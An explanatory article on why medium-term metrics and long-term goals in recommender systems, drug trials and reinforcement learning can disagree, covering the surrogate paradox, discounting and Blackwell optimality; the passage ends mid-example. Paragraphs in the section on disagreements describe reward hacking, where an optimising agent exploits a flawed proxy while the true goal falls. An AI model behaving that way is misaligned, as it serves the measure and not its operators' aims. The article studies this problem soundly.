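# When a Medium-Term Metric and a Long-Term Goal Disagree: Conflicting Rewards in Sequential Decision Systems

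## What does it mean for a medium-term metric and a long-term goal to disagree?

A sequential decision system repeatedly chooses actions and learns from what follows each one. Examples include chatbots, recommender systems that select what each visitor to a website or app sees, and treatment programmes that adjust a patient's medicine from month to month. The people who run these systems mostly care about late outcomes, such as whether a subscriber stays or a patient survives. Because those outcomes take so long to appear, operators guide the systems using earlier measures. The early measure and the late outcome often move together, but when they don't, a system can keep improving on the measure while getting worse at what its operators wanted from it.

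*MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) uses a subscription video service to illustrate three timescales. Each time a subscriber opens the app, the service ranks some videos and sees within seconds whether the subscriber clicks on one. The click is a short-term reward, the field's term for any number that a system receives after acting, coded so that higher is better. By the end of the week, the service knows whether the subscriber has come back. Weekly return is a medium-term metric, which arrives after days or weeks and which people use as a stand-in for a later outcome. Months later, the subscriber renews or cancels, and the renewal rate is the long-term metric.

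### Policies and their values

A policy is a rule that sets which action to take in each situation, or the probability of each action. Putting the videos with the highest predicted click rate on top is one policy, and doing the same but moving suspected clickbait down the list is another. A policy's expected value on a reward is the average that reward would have if the service applied the policy to everyone. It is usually written V(π), where π (pi) is the policy. Each policy on the video service therefore has three values, one each for clicks, weekly return and renewal, and a high value on one does not guarantee a high value on the others.

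Researchers mostly use two models of the decision problem, and Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, set out both. In a contextual bandit each decision stands alone: a situation (the "context") arrives, the system acts, a reward comes back, and the action has no influence on the situation that arrives next. In a Markov decision process the action does have such an influence. The next situation, or "state", depends on the present state and the action taken in it, and on nothing further back. The value of a policy is then a sum over time,

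V(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where E denotes the average over chance, R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Gazi and colleagues give the effective horizon, roughly how far ahead consequences still count, as 1/(1 − γ) steps. A discount factor of 0.9 thus reaches about ten decisions ahead and one of 0.99 about a hundred.

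*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023), a study from Spotify, describes a hypothetical listener who discovers a podcast through one recommendation. Sixty days later the listener still follows the show, partly because the app brought it up again in between. A bandit model that counts streams credits the original recommendation with one stream. In a Markov decision process, that recommendation also changes the listener's state to having tried the show, and later recommendations can build on that.

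Even with a long horizon, a badly chosen reward can favor the wrong policy. If a Markov decision process uses clicks as its reward, a policy's value is the total clicks it will bring in over time, and the policy with the most clicks over a year may not be the one that keeps the most subscribers.

### Proxies, treatment effects and the goal itself

A proxy is any measured quantity that people optimise or read in place of the long-term goal. In *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024) call retention the company's north star, meaning its real objective, but they train the recommender on a proxy reward computed from whether a member plays a recommended title, finishes it or gives it a thumbs-up.

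The treatment effect of a change is the difference between an outcome with the change and the same outcome without it. Engineers estimate it by putting a random group of users on the new policy and comparing them with the rest, who stay on the old one. Replacing policy π with policy π′ has the effect V(π′) − V(π). Each reward has its own V, so one change has one effect on clicks and another on renewal. How late a "long-term" effect has to be is a matter of convention. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, defines the short-run effect as the effect after seven days, or after the length of a typical experiment, and the long-run effect as the effect after some longer time that depends on the context.

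Renewal is also only a metric. The long-term goal may be that subscribers get something worth their money, and people do renew things they no longer want. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) estimates the size of this effect with data from a large payment card network. It follows ten American subscription services, including entertainment services, through the month in which a subscriber's card expired or went missing and the subscriber typically had to enter new details to keep paying. Retention dropped sharply in that month for all ten. In the paper's model of inattention, subscribers make an active choice in an ordinary month with an average probability of only 0.18, and inertia raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average, ranging from 14% to more than 200% across services. These estimates depend on the model and take the initial subscribers as given. A rival model,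 in which people are attentive but find cancelling a nuisance, puts the average increase at 120%. The drop in retention is visible in the data whichever model is used. A service that uses its renewal rate to measure satisfaction therefore also counts subscribers who forgot to cancel.

Time spent has a similar weakness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a viewer with an impulsive side and a deliberate side. In this model, session length may not reflect how much the viewer benefits, even when the deliberate side makes every decision.

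### Four ways to disagree

Suppose that the video service has four policies to choose from, with these invented values.

| Policy | Clicks per user per week | Share who return each week | Share who renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 8 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| C | 7 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. B and C both beat D in every column, so nobody who wants more of each reward has a reason to pick D, however much weight they give to each. No policy dominates A, B or C, because A leads on clicks, B on weekly return and C on renewal. These three form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one reward without doing worse on another. The frontier depends on which rewards count. If clicks have no value in themselves, every other policy dominates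 A, and only B and C remain on the frontier.

To say that weekly return and renewal "disagree" may mean any of four things:

1. Weak correlation: people who return often are not much likelier to renew than people who do not.
2. Opposite effects: some particular change raises one measure and lowers the other.
3. Different rankings: at least one pair of policies stands in one order on weekly return and in the opposite order on renewal.
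4. Different best policies: the policy with the highest weekly return is not the one with the highest renewal.

Three of these are visible in the table. Moving from B to C lowers weekly return by 0.05 and raises renewal by 0.10, so the effects are opposite. The policies rank B, C, D, A by weekly return and C, B, D, A by renewal. Only one of the six pairs changes places, but it is the top pair, so the best policies differ as well. A manager who chooses by weekly return will pick B. Renewal is 0.10 higher under B than under A, the policy chosen by clicks, but 0.10 lower than under C. If A and D had changed places instead, the rankings would still have differed, but the manager would have lost nothing.

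Two rewards can rank policies differently and still have the same best policy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards "hackable" if there exist two policies π and π′ such that π′ is strictly better than π on one reward and strictly worse on the other. Their illustration is a household robot that cleans any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 respectively and the proxy counts each as 1, then cleaning the attic and bedroom beats cleaning only the kitchen on the proxy (2 to 1) but loses on the true reward (2.5 to 3). Yet a robot that is free to clean all three rooms will do so under either reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states the general result that two rewards that order all policies alike have the same optimal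 policies, but two rewards with the same optimal policies can order the other policies differently.

The implication does hold in the other direction. If no policy is best on both rewards, then a policy that is best on weekly return must be strictly worse on renewal than one that is best on renewal, and the second must be strictly worse than the first on weekly return. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, and switching from one to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. However, a service may run hundreds of experiments in which the two measures agree without ever comparing B with C.

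Weak correlation is the exception, because the table contains only averages over users, not data on individuals. Correlation across users therefore leaves the other three questions open, as an example shows. Suppose half of the subscribers have plenty of free time and half have little. Under B, the first half return in a given week with probability 0.80 and renew with probability 0.85, while the busy half return with probability 0.30 and renew with probability 0.35, which gives the table's averages of 0.55 and 0.60. If chance alone links return and renewal within each half, then 71% of the users who came back go on to renew, against 46% of the rest, and an analyst could reasonably call weekly return a good predictor. Suppose C then lowers weekly return by 0.05 and raises renewal by 0.10 in both halves. Weekly return still predicts renewal about as well as before (82.5% against 57.5%), even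 though the change moved the two in opposite directions. Free time produces the correlation, and changing how videos are ranked doesn't give users more of it. Sigerson and colleagues name this confounder when they warn that correlations between early and late measures on platforms need not reflect cause and effect.

A metric can also be uncorrelated with the goal across people and still rank policies correctly. Suppose all subscribers are alike, and whether each one returns is independent of whether they renew. Then the correlation between weekly return and renewal across people under any one policy is exactly zero. But if the service had only A, B and D to choose from, weekly return and renewal would rank them identically, so choosing by weekly return would also give the highest renewal rate.

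Medical researchers faced this problem early because trials of new drugs often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes two tests for such a measurement. The first is whether it is associated with the final outcome in individual patients, and the second is whether a treatment's effect on it reliably predicts the treatment's effect on the final outcome. In operable breast cancer, patients whose tumour has disappeared after drug treatment before surgery do markedly better afterwards, so tumour disappearance passes the first test, but it fails the second. In the extreme case, called the "surrogate paradox", a change improves a good predictor of the goal but harms the goal itself. A move from C back to B would be an example.

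Correlation across situations is no safer than correlation across people. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) studied settings, including simulated traffic control and blood glucose regulation, where a proxy correlated with the true reward under an ordinary policy. Once a system optimised the proxy, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below what the ordinary policy had achieved. For reasons like these, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) calls it naive to select the proxies that correlate best with the long-term outcome. A correlation over experiments, with one data point for each change, comes closer to what a decision-maker needs. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) rates metrics this way, by how well their short-term movement matches the long-term movement of the north star metric.

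### Why anyone uses early signals

Even if C is the best policy on renewal, three practical problems make it hard for the service to choose a policy by that measure. The most obvious is that renewals provide much less data than clicks. A subscriber who opens the app every day supplies clicks from about thirty rankings for each monthly renewal.

Credit is harder to assign for a renewal than for a click. Rastogi and colleagues point out that a click can be credited to the ranking the user was looking at. A renewal, however, follows weeks of rankings, searches and inactivity. Maystre and colleagues describe a single recommendation as a tiny part of a noisy sixty-day experience, and they see no obvious way to divide the credit for a lasting habit among the recommendation that started it, the later reminders and the playlist the listener heard beforehand.

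Typical experiments on platforms also last from three days to three months, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and the workshop's participants agreed that nobody could run them long enough to observe the quarterly or yearly outcomes that companies care about. Waiting is a further problem for systems that retrain continually. Pan and colleagues note that a member may take several weeks to finish a show, and that a recommender that waits for the result becomes out of date and does particularly badly with new titles. Netflix therefore predicts the missing feedback from the feedback it already has.

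Weekly return is an attractive compromise because it can be measured later than a click but much sooner than a renewal. Netflix had adopted something similar by 2015, when *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) described experiments that aimed at both retention and medium-term engagement. A given service may also have no conflict to worry about. Maystre and colleagues, who set out to optimise for the long term, concede that showing people whatever they are most likely to stream right now could turn out to be nearly optimal, and that testing this requires a working long-term alternative.

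## How can a change improve a good predictor of the goal and harm the goal?

Moving the video service from policy C back to policy B raises weekly return but lowers renewal, even though subscribers who return often are more likely to renew under either policy. This is an example of the surrogate paradox. Medical statisticians worked out most of its theory because doctors had prescribed drugs that improved a test result but killed patients. They analyzed a single change that some people get and others do not, so their analysis applies even where no system learns from the results.

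### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a standard for surrogate endpoints from which most later work starts. He wanted a surrogate to be associated with the true outcome and also to capture whatever the treatment does to that outcome. The requirement of capture has a precise form. Write T for the change (1 for people who get it, 0 for people who do not), S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Among people with the same value of S, the outcome must not depend on T:

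P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

On the video service, S could be weekly viewing hours and Y renewal. Two subscribers who both watch six hours a week must then have the same chance of renewing, whether they saw the old ranking or the new one. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how analysts test this by regressing the outcome on both the treatment and the surrogate and checking whether the treatment's coefficient falls to zero.

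*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) lists objections to Prentice's criteria for surrogates. Few surrogates carry the whole effect of a treatment. A coefficient may be nonzero even when a trial cannot distinguish it from zero, so the test can reject a bad surrogate but cannot prove that one is good. The criteria also don't account for a hidden cause of both surrogate and outcome.

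Statisticians later proposed stricter standards. One requires that a treatment that leaves a person's surrogate unchanged also leave that person's outcome unchanged. Another, the "strong surrogate", requires the treatment's entire effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can lower the outcome even when the surrogate meets these standards, the treatment raises the surrogate, and raising the surrogate raises the outcome. They called this the "surrogate paradox". Other writers use the name more loosely, for any case where the surrogate correlates with the outcome and the treatment moves the two in opposite directions.

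Their illustration is inspired by drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, but its numbers are invented. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces it. In the example, patients come in two types that doctors cannot tell apart, and the drug affects survival only through the heart rhythm.

| Type of patient | Share of patients | Rhythm controlled without drug | Rhythm controlled with drug | Survive if uncontrolled | Survive if controlled |
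|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |
| Robust | 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |

Overall, the drug raises the share of patients with a controlled rhythm by 62.2 percentage points, from 30.8% to 93.0%. Controlling everybody's rhythm, compared with controlling nobody's, would raise survival by 30.1 points. The drug nevertheless lowers survival by 4.9 points, from 97.4% to 92.5%, whereas multiplying the two effects predicts a rise of about 19 points. Nearly all the improvement in rhythm goes to robust patients, who would have lived anyway, while the drug makes control less likely in the patients who die without a controlled rhythm. Yin and colleagues note that the multiplication is correct for a strong surrogate if no hidden factor influences both surrogate and outcome. Here the patient's type influences both.

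In the same example, comparing people with equal surrogate values can mislead. By construction, the drug affects survival only through the rhythm. Yet among patients whose rhythm stays uncontrolled, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% with it. This is because 99% of the uncontrolled patients are robust without the drug, while 90% are vulnerable with it. Random assignment gave both arms the same mix of types, but selecting only the uncontrolled patients undoes that balance, because the drug and the patient's type both affect whose rhythm stays uncontrolled. The surrogate would fail Prentice's test on these data, and an analyst could easily and wrongly conclude that the drug was killing patients directly.

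### Direct harm

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, traced the paradox to three possible causes. The simplest is that the change harms the goal by a path that bypasses the surrogate. If effects add up, the total effect on the goal is

(effect on the surrogate) × (what a unit of the surrogate is worth) + (direct effect).

Suppose the video service starts sending reminder emails, which raise weekly return by 10 points. If each point of return raises renewal by 0.2 points, the emails raise renewal by 2 points through return. If they also annoy people enough to lower renewal directly by 5 points, renewal falls by 3 points overall.

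A change can improve a score and harm the outcome it predicts even when the two are perfectly correlated. Suppose the outcome Y always equals the score S under the old version and always equals S minus 3 under the new one. The correlation is exactly 1 within each version, but if the new version raises everyone's score by 2, everyone's outcome falls by 1.

Buyse and colleagues say that a surrogate should ideally lie on the path from treatment to outcome, but MacCormick and colleagues reply that it can be useful without causing the outcome. On the video service, for example, pressing the thumbs-up button doesn't make anyone renew, but better programmes may lead to more thumbs-up and more renewals. Relying on such a measure is risky because some changes move it alone. A bigger button would bring in more thumbs-up without improving anything.

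The best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. In the trial, investigators first gave each patient such a drug and kept only those whose extra beats it suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or take a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. Their 1991 report covers the 1,498 patients who received encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Heart rhythm disturbances caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

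Every patient in the comparison had already shown the desired response in the surrogate, so the result can't be explained by the investigators having picked people whose heartbeats the drugs could not improve. The usual explanation for the deaths is that the drugs themselves caused dangerous heart rhythms. A follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, ended early because of deaths in the first two weeks of treatment. Yin and colleagues repeat a figure of more than 50,000 deaths from flecainide, sold as Tambocor, in ordinary medical use, but this is an extrapolation and much less certain than the trial's own count.

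### A hidden common cause

The surrogate and the goal may also be correlated because something else affects both, as free time does on the video service. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, warn that forecasts that ignore free time overstate the effect of extra viewing on retention.

Suppose half of the subscribers have time to spare, watch 12 hours a week and renew with probability 0.85. The other half are busy, watch 4 hours and renew with probability 0.45. Across subscribers, each additional hour of weekly viewing is associated with a renewal rate 5 points higher. Now suppose the service starts the next episode automatically, and everyone watches an extra hour a week. Suppose also that this extra hour lowers renewal by 3 points because people regret the lost sleep. Mean viewing rises from 8 to 9 hours. Predicting from the correlation,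 we would expect renewal to rise from 65% to 70%, but it falls to 62%.

A randomised experiment gives a sound estimate of what automatic play does to hours, but it doesn't remove the problem. Nobody assigns hours at random, so the link from hours to renewal still comes from comparing people who have time with people who don't.

A hidden common cause more easily creates false hope than harm. If viewing had no effect on renewal, the same change would have left renewal at 65%. Renewal falls here only because an added hour of viewing reduces it, an effect the correlation hides. Under the strict definition of Chen, Geng and Jia, the example isn't a surrogate paradox, because raising the surrogate lowers the goal. It is one under the looser definition, which describes the situation of a manager who knows only the correlation.

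### Gains for people to whom the surrogate does not matter

VanderWeele's remaining cause is that the change may improve the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the goal in different people. In a hypothetical example from Bibaut and colleagues, a change to a subscription service greatly increases viewing among subscribers who were unlikely to leave and slightly reduces it among those who were likely to.

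In a hypothetical service with 1,000 subscribers, 800 are loyal. They watch 10 hours a week, and 98% of them renew however much they watch. The other 200 are wavering. They watch 2 hours a week, 50% of them renew, and their renewal rate falls by 20 percentage points for each weekly hour of viewing they lose. A new ranking favours long series. Loyal subscribers then watch an hour more a week, while wavering subscribers find less that suits them and watch half an hour less.

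| | 800 loyal | 200 wavering | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly hours before | 10 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Weekly hours after | 11 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| Renewal before | 98% | 50% | 88.4% |
| Renewal after | 98% | 40% | 86.4% |

The service gains 700 hours of viewing a week and loses 20 renewals. Watching more harms no one in this example, and the new ranking affects renewal only through hours. But loyal subscribers supply 8,000 of the original 8,400 hours, and how much they watch doesn't change whether they renew, so the mean over all hours mostly reflects viewing that has no effect on renewals.

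The usual checks on a metric would miss this. Before the change, the correlation between a subscriber's hours and renewal is 0.60. A straight line through the two groups has a slope of 6 percentage points of renewal per hour, so it forecasts that renewal will rise to 92.6%. After the change, the correlation is 0.68. Hours now predict renewal better than before, so an analyst who tracks the correlation would be reassured.

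Hours even satisfy Prentice's condition here. Under either ranking, a wavering subscriber who watches 1.5 hours renews with probability 0.40, and a loyal one renews with probability 0.98. Hours alone are enough to tell the two groups apart.

The three causes can occur together. Loyalty is also a hidden common cause in this example, because it is associated with both long hours and renewal. The invented heart-patient example also combines a hidden type with a drug that helps the wrong people. VanderWeele also phrased the three causes as questions to ask about a proposed surrogate, and MacCormick and colleagues say that someone who can answer "probably not" to each may trust the surrogate more. They concede that the answers are subjective and depend on background knowledge. Someone who knew that wavering subscribers dislike long series could have answered correctly, but could not have learned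 this from the hours and renewals before the change.

### Conditions that exclude the paradox

Three conditions together guarantee that a change which raises the surrogate does not lower the goal. Wang and Taylor published conditions of this kind in 2002. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, attach similar ones to their method for finding genes whose activity foretells the antibody response to a flu vaccine. In terms of the video service:

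1. The outcome rises with the surrogate. Under the old version, subscribers with more hours renew at least as often as subscribers with fewer.
2. The change shifts the surrogate upwards everywhere. Whatever number of hours one picks, at least as many subscribers exceed it with the change as without.
3. No harm remains once the surrogate is fixed. Among subscribers with the same hours, those with the change renew at least as often as those without.

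The proof takes one line of algebra. Let μ₀(s) be the mean outcome of people with surrogate value s under the old version and μ₁(s) the same under the new one, and let S₀ and S₁ be the surrogate under each. The effect of the change on the goal is

E[μ₁(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)] = E[μ₁(S₁) − μ₀(S₁)] + (E[μ₀(S₁)] − E[μ₀(S₀)]).

Condition 3 ensures that the part in square brackets is not negative on average. The part in round brackets cannot be negative either, because μ₀ rises with the surrogate (condition 1) and the change shifts the surrogate's whole distribution upwards (condition 2). The argument holds whether or not the surrogate causes the outcome.

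Each example above breaks one of the conditions. The new ranking breaks condition 2 because nobody watched less than 2 hours before it and 200 people do afterwards, so a higher mean was not enough. The emails and automatic play break condition 3 because people with a given amount of activity renew less often under the change than people with the same activity did without it. The invented heart patient example also breaks condition 3, since the survival rates of patients with uncontrolled rhythm are 10% and 97%.

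A new experiment can directly check only condition 2, because that condition concerns the surrogate alone. After a week, the service can compare the spread of hours in the two groups without waiting for renewals. Condition 1 concerns the old version, so the service can check it against past records, provided the relation between hours and renewal has not shifted since. Checking condition 3 requires the late outcomes of people who have had the change, and a service that had those outcomes would not need a surrogate. In practice, researchers check condition 3 in an earlier study of a similar change and assume that it also holds for the new one. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, think the relation is unlikely to stay exactly the same from one study to the next, so they calculate how far it would have to shift before a harmful effect became likely.

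A change can fail a condition without harming the goal. Suppose the loyal subscribers' renewal rate had started at 90% and risen 5 percentage points for each extra hour. The same change would then have gained 40 renewals among them and lost 20 among the wavering subscribers, a net gain of 20, even though condition 2 would still have failed.

Yin and colleagues found a test that needs no late outcomes from the new treatment. Its basic form applies to a strong surrogate when both the surrogate and the outcome are yes-or-no. It uses the outcomes of patients on the standard treatment, the surrogate values of patients on the new one, and the average causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome. If that effect exceeds a threshold, the paradox is impossible, whatever hidden factors exist. For the invented heart patients, the threshold is 0.372, the sum of the share of patients on the drug whose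 rhythm stays uncontrolled (0.070) and the share of untreated patients who have a controlled rhythm and survive (0.302). The causal effect of rhythm control is 0.301, below the threshold, so the test cannot rule out the paradox. The data are compatible with a fall in survival of up to 7.1 percentage points, and the true fall is 4.9.

They also prove that the test can hardly be improved using observable data of this kind, because whenever the test fails, some arrangement of hidden factors fits the same data and produces the paradox. Using the test still requires knowing the causal effect of the surrogate, which cannot be learned from ordinary records when there is a hidden common cause.

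Evidence from many past experiments is a different kind of safeguard, which VanderWeele considered the most effective, according to Shafie Khorassani and colleagues. Each past trial provides its effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, and the joint distribution of these effects across trials can be used to estimate the chance that the next trial will raise the surrogate but lower the outcome. Even when the two effects are very strongly correlated, some risk remains if treatments typically do little for the outcome, because a small deviation can turn a small benefit into a harm. Platforms that run many experiments can use the same approach. Bibaut and colleagues use past experiments to correct the surrogate index, a forecast of the late outcome from several early measures that normally depends on Prentice's condition.

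All of these conditions protect averages, so a change can raise both mean hours and overall renewal and still drive away some subscribers whose viewing looks healthy. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) credits Ma and colleagues with limits on how many individuals can be harmed this way. The paper's own criterion requires a surrogate score to stay positively aligned with the treatment's effect on individuals' outcomes across a specified range of populations.

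### Tumour response and survival

Cancer patients whose tumours shrink under treatment live longer than those whose tumours don't, so doctors often use the response rate, the share of patients with a substantial shrinkage, as a stand-in for survival. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports an analysis by Ritchie and colleagues of 24 randomised trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. Across these trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on response and its effect on survival was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.89. A drug's effect on response therefore helps predict its effect on survival, but not reliably.

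Tumour response and survival disagreed for olaparib, a drug for ovarian cancer in women with an inherited BRCA mutation. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in December 2014 under its accelerated approval pathway, which allows approval based on a surrogate and requires a confirmatory trial afterwards. Zettler (2025) reports in *Assessment of Objective Response Rate by Investigator vs. Blinded Independent Central Review* that the approval relied on the response rate among 137 patients, all of whom took the drug. The confirmatory trial, SOLO-3, randomly assigned 266 patients, two to olaparib for every one to a chemotherapy of the doctor's choice. Tumours responded in 72% of patients on olaparib and 51% of those on chemotherapy. Zettler describes the effect on survival as negative, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug for this use.

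The evidence of harm is much weaker here than in the heart trial. Over all SOLO-3 patients, survival was about the same on both treatments. Among women who had already had at least three rounds of chemotherapy, the group for which the agency had approved the drug, median survival was 29.9 months on olaparib and 39.4 on chemotherapy. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of death rates in this group was 0.84 to 2.18, which includes no difference. SOLO-3 does establish that the higher response rate did not bring longer survival. Zettler offers toxicity as one general reason for such failures, since side effects can kill patients or interrupt their treatment, and tumour size measures neither.

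Improving a surrogate can also improve the goal. Hsiao and colleagues cite Jardiance, a diabetes drug that the agency approved because it lowered blood sugar. Two years later, results showed that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. Yin and colleagues cite a finding that cholesterol-lowering drugs increased overall mortality, but statins also lower cholesterol and do prolong life. A surrogate that works for one drug may therefore fail for another that changes it by a different mechanism.

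### The cost of waiting

Waiting for the real outcome would avoid this problem, but patients die in the meantime. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated how much longer patients lived because they did not have to wait. They studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over. An estimated 178,708 of these patients received one of the drugs during the period of early access. The researchers used survival results from the trials to model how long these patients lived and how long they would have lived on standard treatment. Early access added an estimated 76,164 years of life, about five months per patient.

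Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of the gains. Of the 90 uses, 41 brought no gain and four brought a loss. Nearly half of the patients (48%) took drugs for uses that showed no survival benefit, and 17% took them for uses that later lost their approval. The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American assessors commonly treat as good value.

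Four losses among 90 suggest that harm is much rarer than an improvement in the surrogate that brings no benefit, but neither count is exact. The researchers used survival estimates whether or not they were statistically significant, so some of the losses may be due to chance. They also assumed no gain where trials had produced no survival data, which inflates the number of drugs that seem useless. Where the records did not show which of several similar uses a patient had received a drug for, they assumed the one with the largest survival gain, which raises the estimated benefit.

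Always waiting for survival data would have forgone a large benefit, and the patients in most urgent need may reasonably accept a drug that could turn out not to work. But the benefit also depended on how quickly survival data replaced the surrogate. Among breast cancer drugs, uses with a survival benefit spent 16 months on average in the early-access stage, and uses without one spent 36, so most of the early access went to drugs that did not prolong life. The 31,245 breast cancer patients gained 1,648 years of life in total, at a cost of $7.4 billion. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their model to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost over all cancers fell from about $263,000 to $179,000 per year of life gained. Of the 51 uses that the agency later approved fully, only 25 had evidence of longer survival, and it approved the other 26 on surrogates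 again.

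## Why can an agent that maximises an early reward end up far from the goal?

Unlike a drug trial, which tests one change, training a recommender involves making thousands of small changes and keeping those that raise the reward. A flaw in the reward that would barely matter in a single comparison can therefore matter a great deal, because training moves towards the policies that score best, including any that score well only because of the flaw.

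Reinforcement learning is the study of such training, and the system that chooses the actions is called an agent. An agent that learns perfectly can still miss the goal, either because it maximises the right reward but gives too little weight to the future, or because it maximises a reward that differs from the goal.

### Too little weight on the future

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. With discount factor γ, the later reward is worth 2γ³ today, so the agent waits only if 2γ³ > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.794. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 1.46 and waits, while one with γ = 0.75 values it at 0.84 and takes the reward of 1.

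The longer a reward is delayed, the higher the discount factor must be for the agent to pursue it. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that can stay put and collect a small reward at every step, or walk H steps and then collect a large reward at every step. Walking is worth more only if γ^H exceeds the small reward divided by the large one. If the small reward is half the large one, the threshold for γ is 0.794 for a walk of three steps, 0.933 for ten and 0.993 for a hundred. Denis also proves that a designer who knows only two of the three quantities (the distance and the two rewards) cannot pick a discount factor that is sure to be high enough.

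For any one environment, though, some discount factor below 1 is high enough. The statistician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy, now called Blackwell optimal, that is optimal for all discount factors above some threshold. There are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and the value of each is one polynomial in γ divided by another. Two such curves either coincide or cross finitely many times, so after the last crossing one policy stays optimal until γ reaches 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) adds the corollary that the range from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. If the agent could also choose a reward of 3 after ten steps, it would take the 1 for γ below 0.794, the 2 for γ between 0.794 and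 0.944, and the 3 above that, so taking the 3 is the Blackwell optimal policy.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, prove that every policy that is optimal at a discount factor above the threshold also earns the highest possible long-run average reward per step. They give an upper bound on the threshold that holds in any finite environment, and *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends this kind of bound to two-player games.

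Blackwell optimality also breaks ties between policies with the same undiscounted total reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to train language models that answer correctly as often as possible and, subject to that, reason as briefly as possible. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 1,000 steps of reasoning and another succeeds 89% of the time after 100. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.999988. At lower values, an agent that maximises discounted reward chooses the faster, less accurate policy.

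Raising the discount factor γ to correct an agent's behaviour can make it worse. Suppose policy A earns 0.4 now and 1 two steps later, while policy B earns 1.3 after one step. A has the larger total, 1.4 against 1.3. An agent with γ = 0.4 prefers A, one with γ = 0.7 prefers B, and one with γ = 0.9 prefers A again. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reports more generally that the loss from too low a discount factor does not shrink steadily as the factor rises.

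Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the threshold for γ varies even between environments of the same family, and that it is hard to compute even when every transition and reward is known. Setting γ very close to 1 to be safe slows learning, because the error of most methods grows with 1/(1 − γ). In their small navigation task, the threshold was about 0.83. Agents with a lower γ settled on a worse policy, and agents with a much higher γ took longer to find the best one.

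An agent can also miss the goal when its discount factor is barely above the threshold. The two policies have equal value at the threshold, so just above it the better one is better by less than the learning error. Denis set the discount factor less than one ten-billionth above a threshold of about 0.847 and used a learning algorithm with a proven near-optimality guarantee. In all five runs, the algorithm settled on the small nearby reward after about 26 billion samples. With a discount factor of 0.85 and a looser error tolerance, it found the large reward in all five runs after about 100 billion samples each.

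### Loops

Raising the discount factor works least well where an agent can return to earlier states. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from a first state to a second. From there it can finish, for another reward of −1, or return to the first state for a reward equal to the discount factor.

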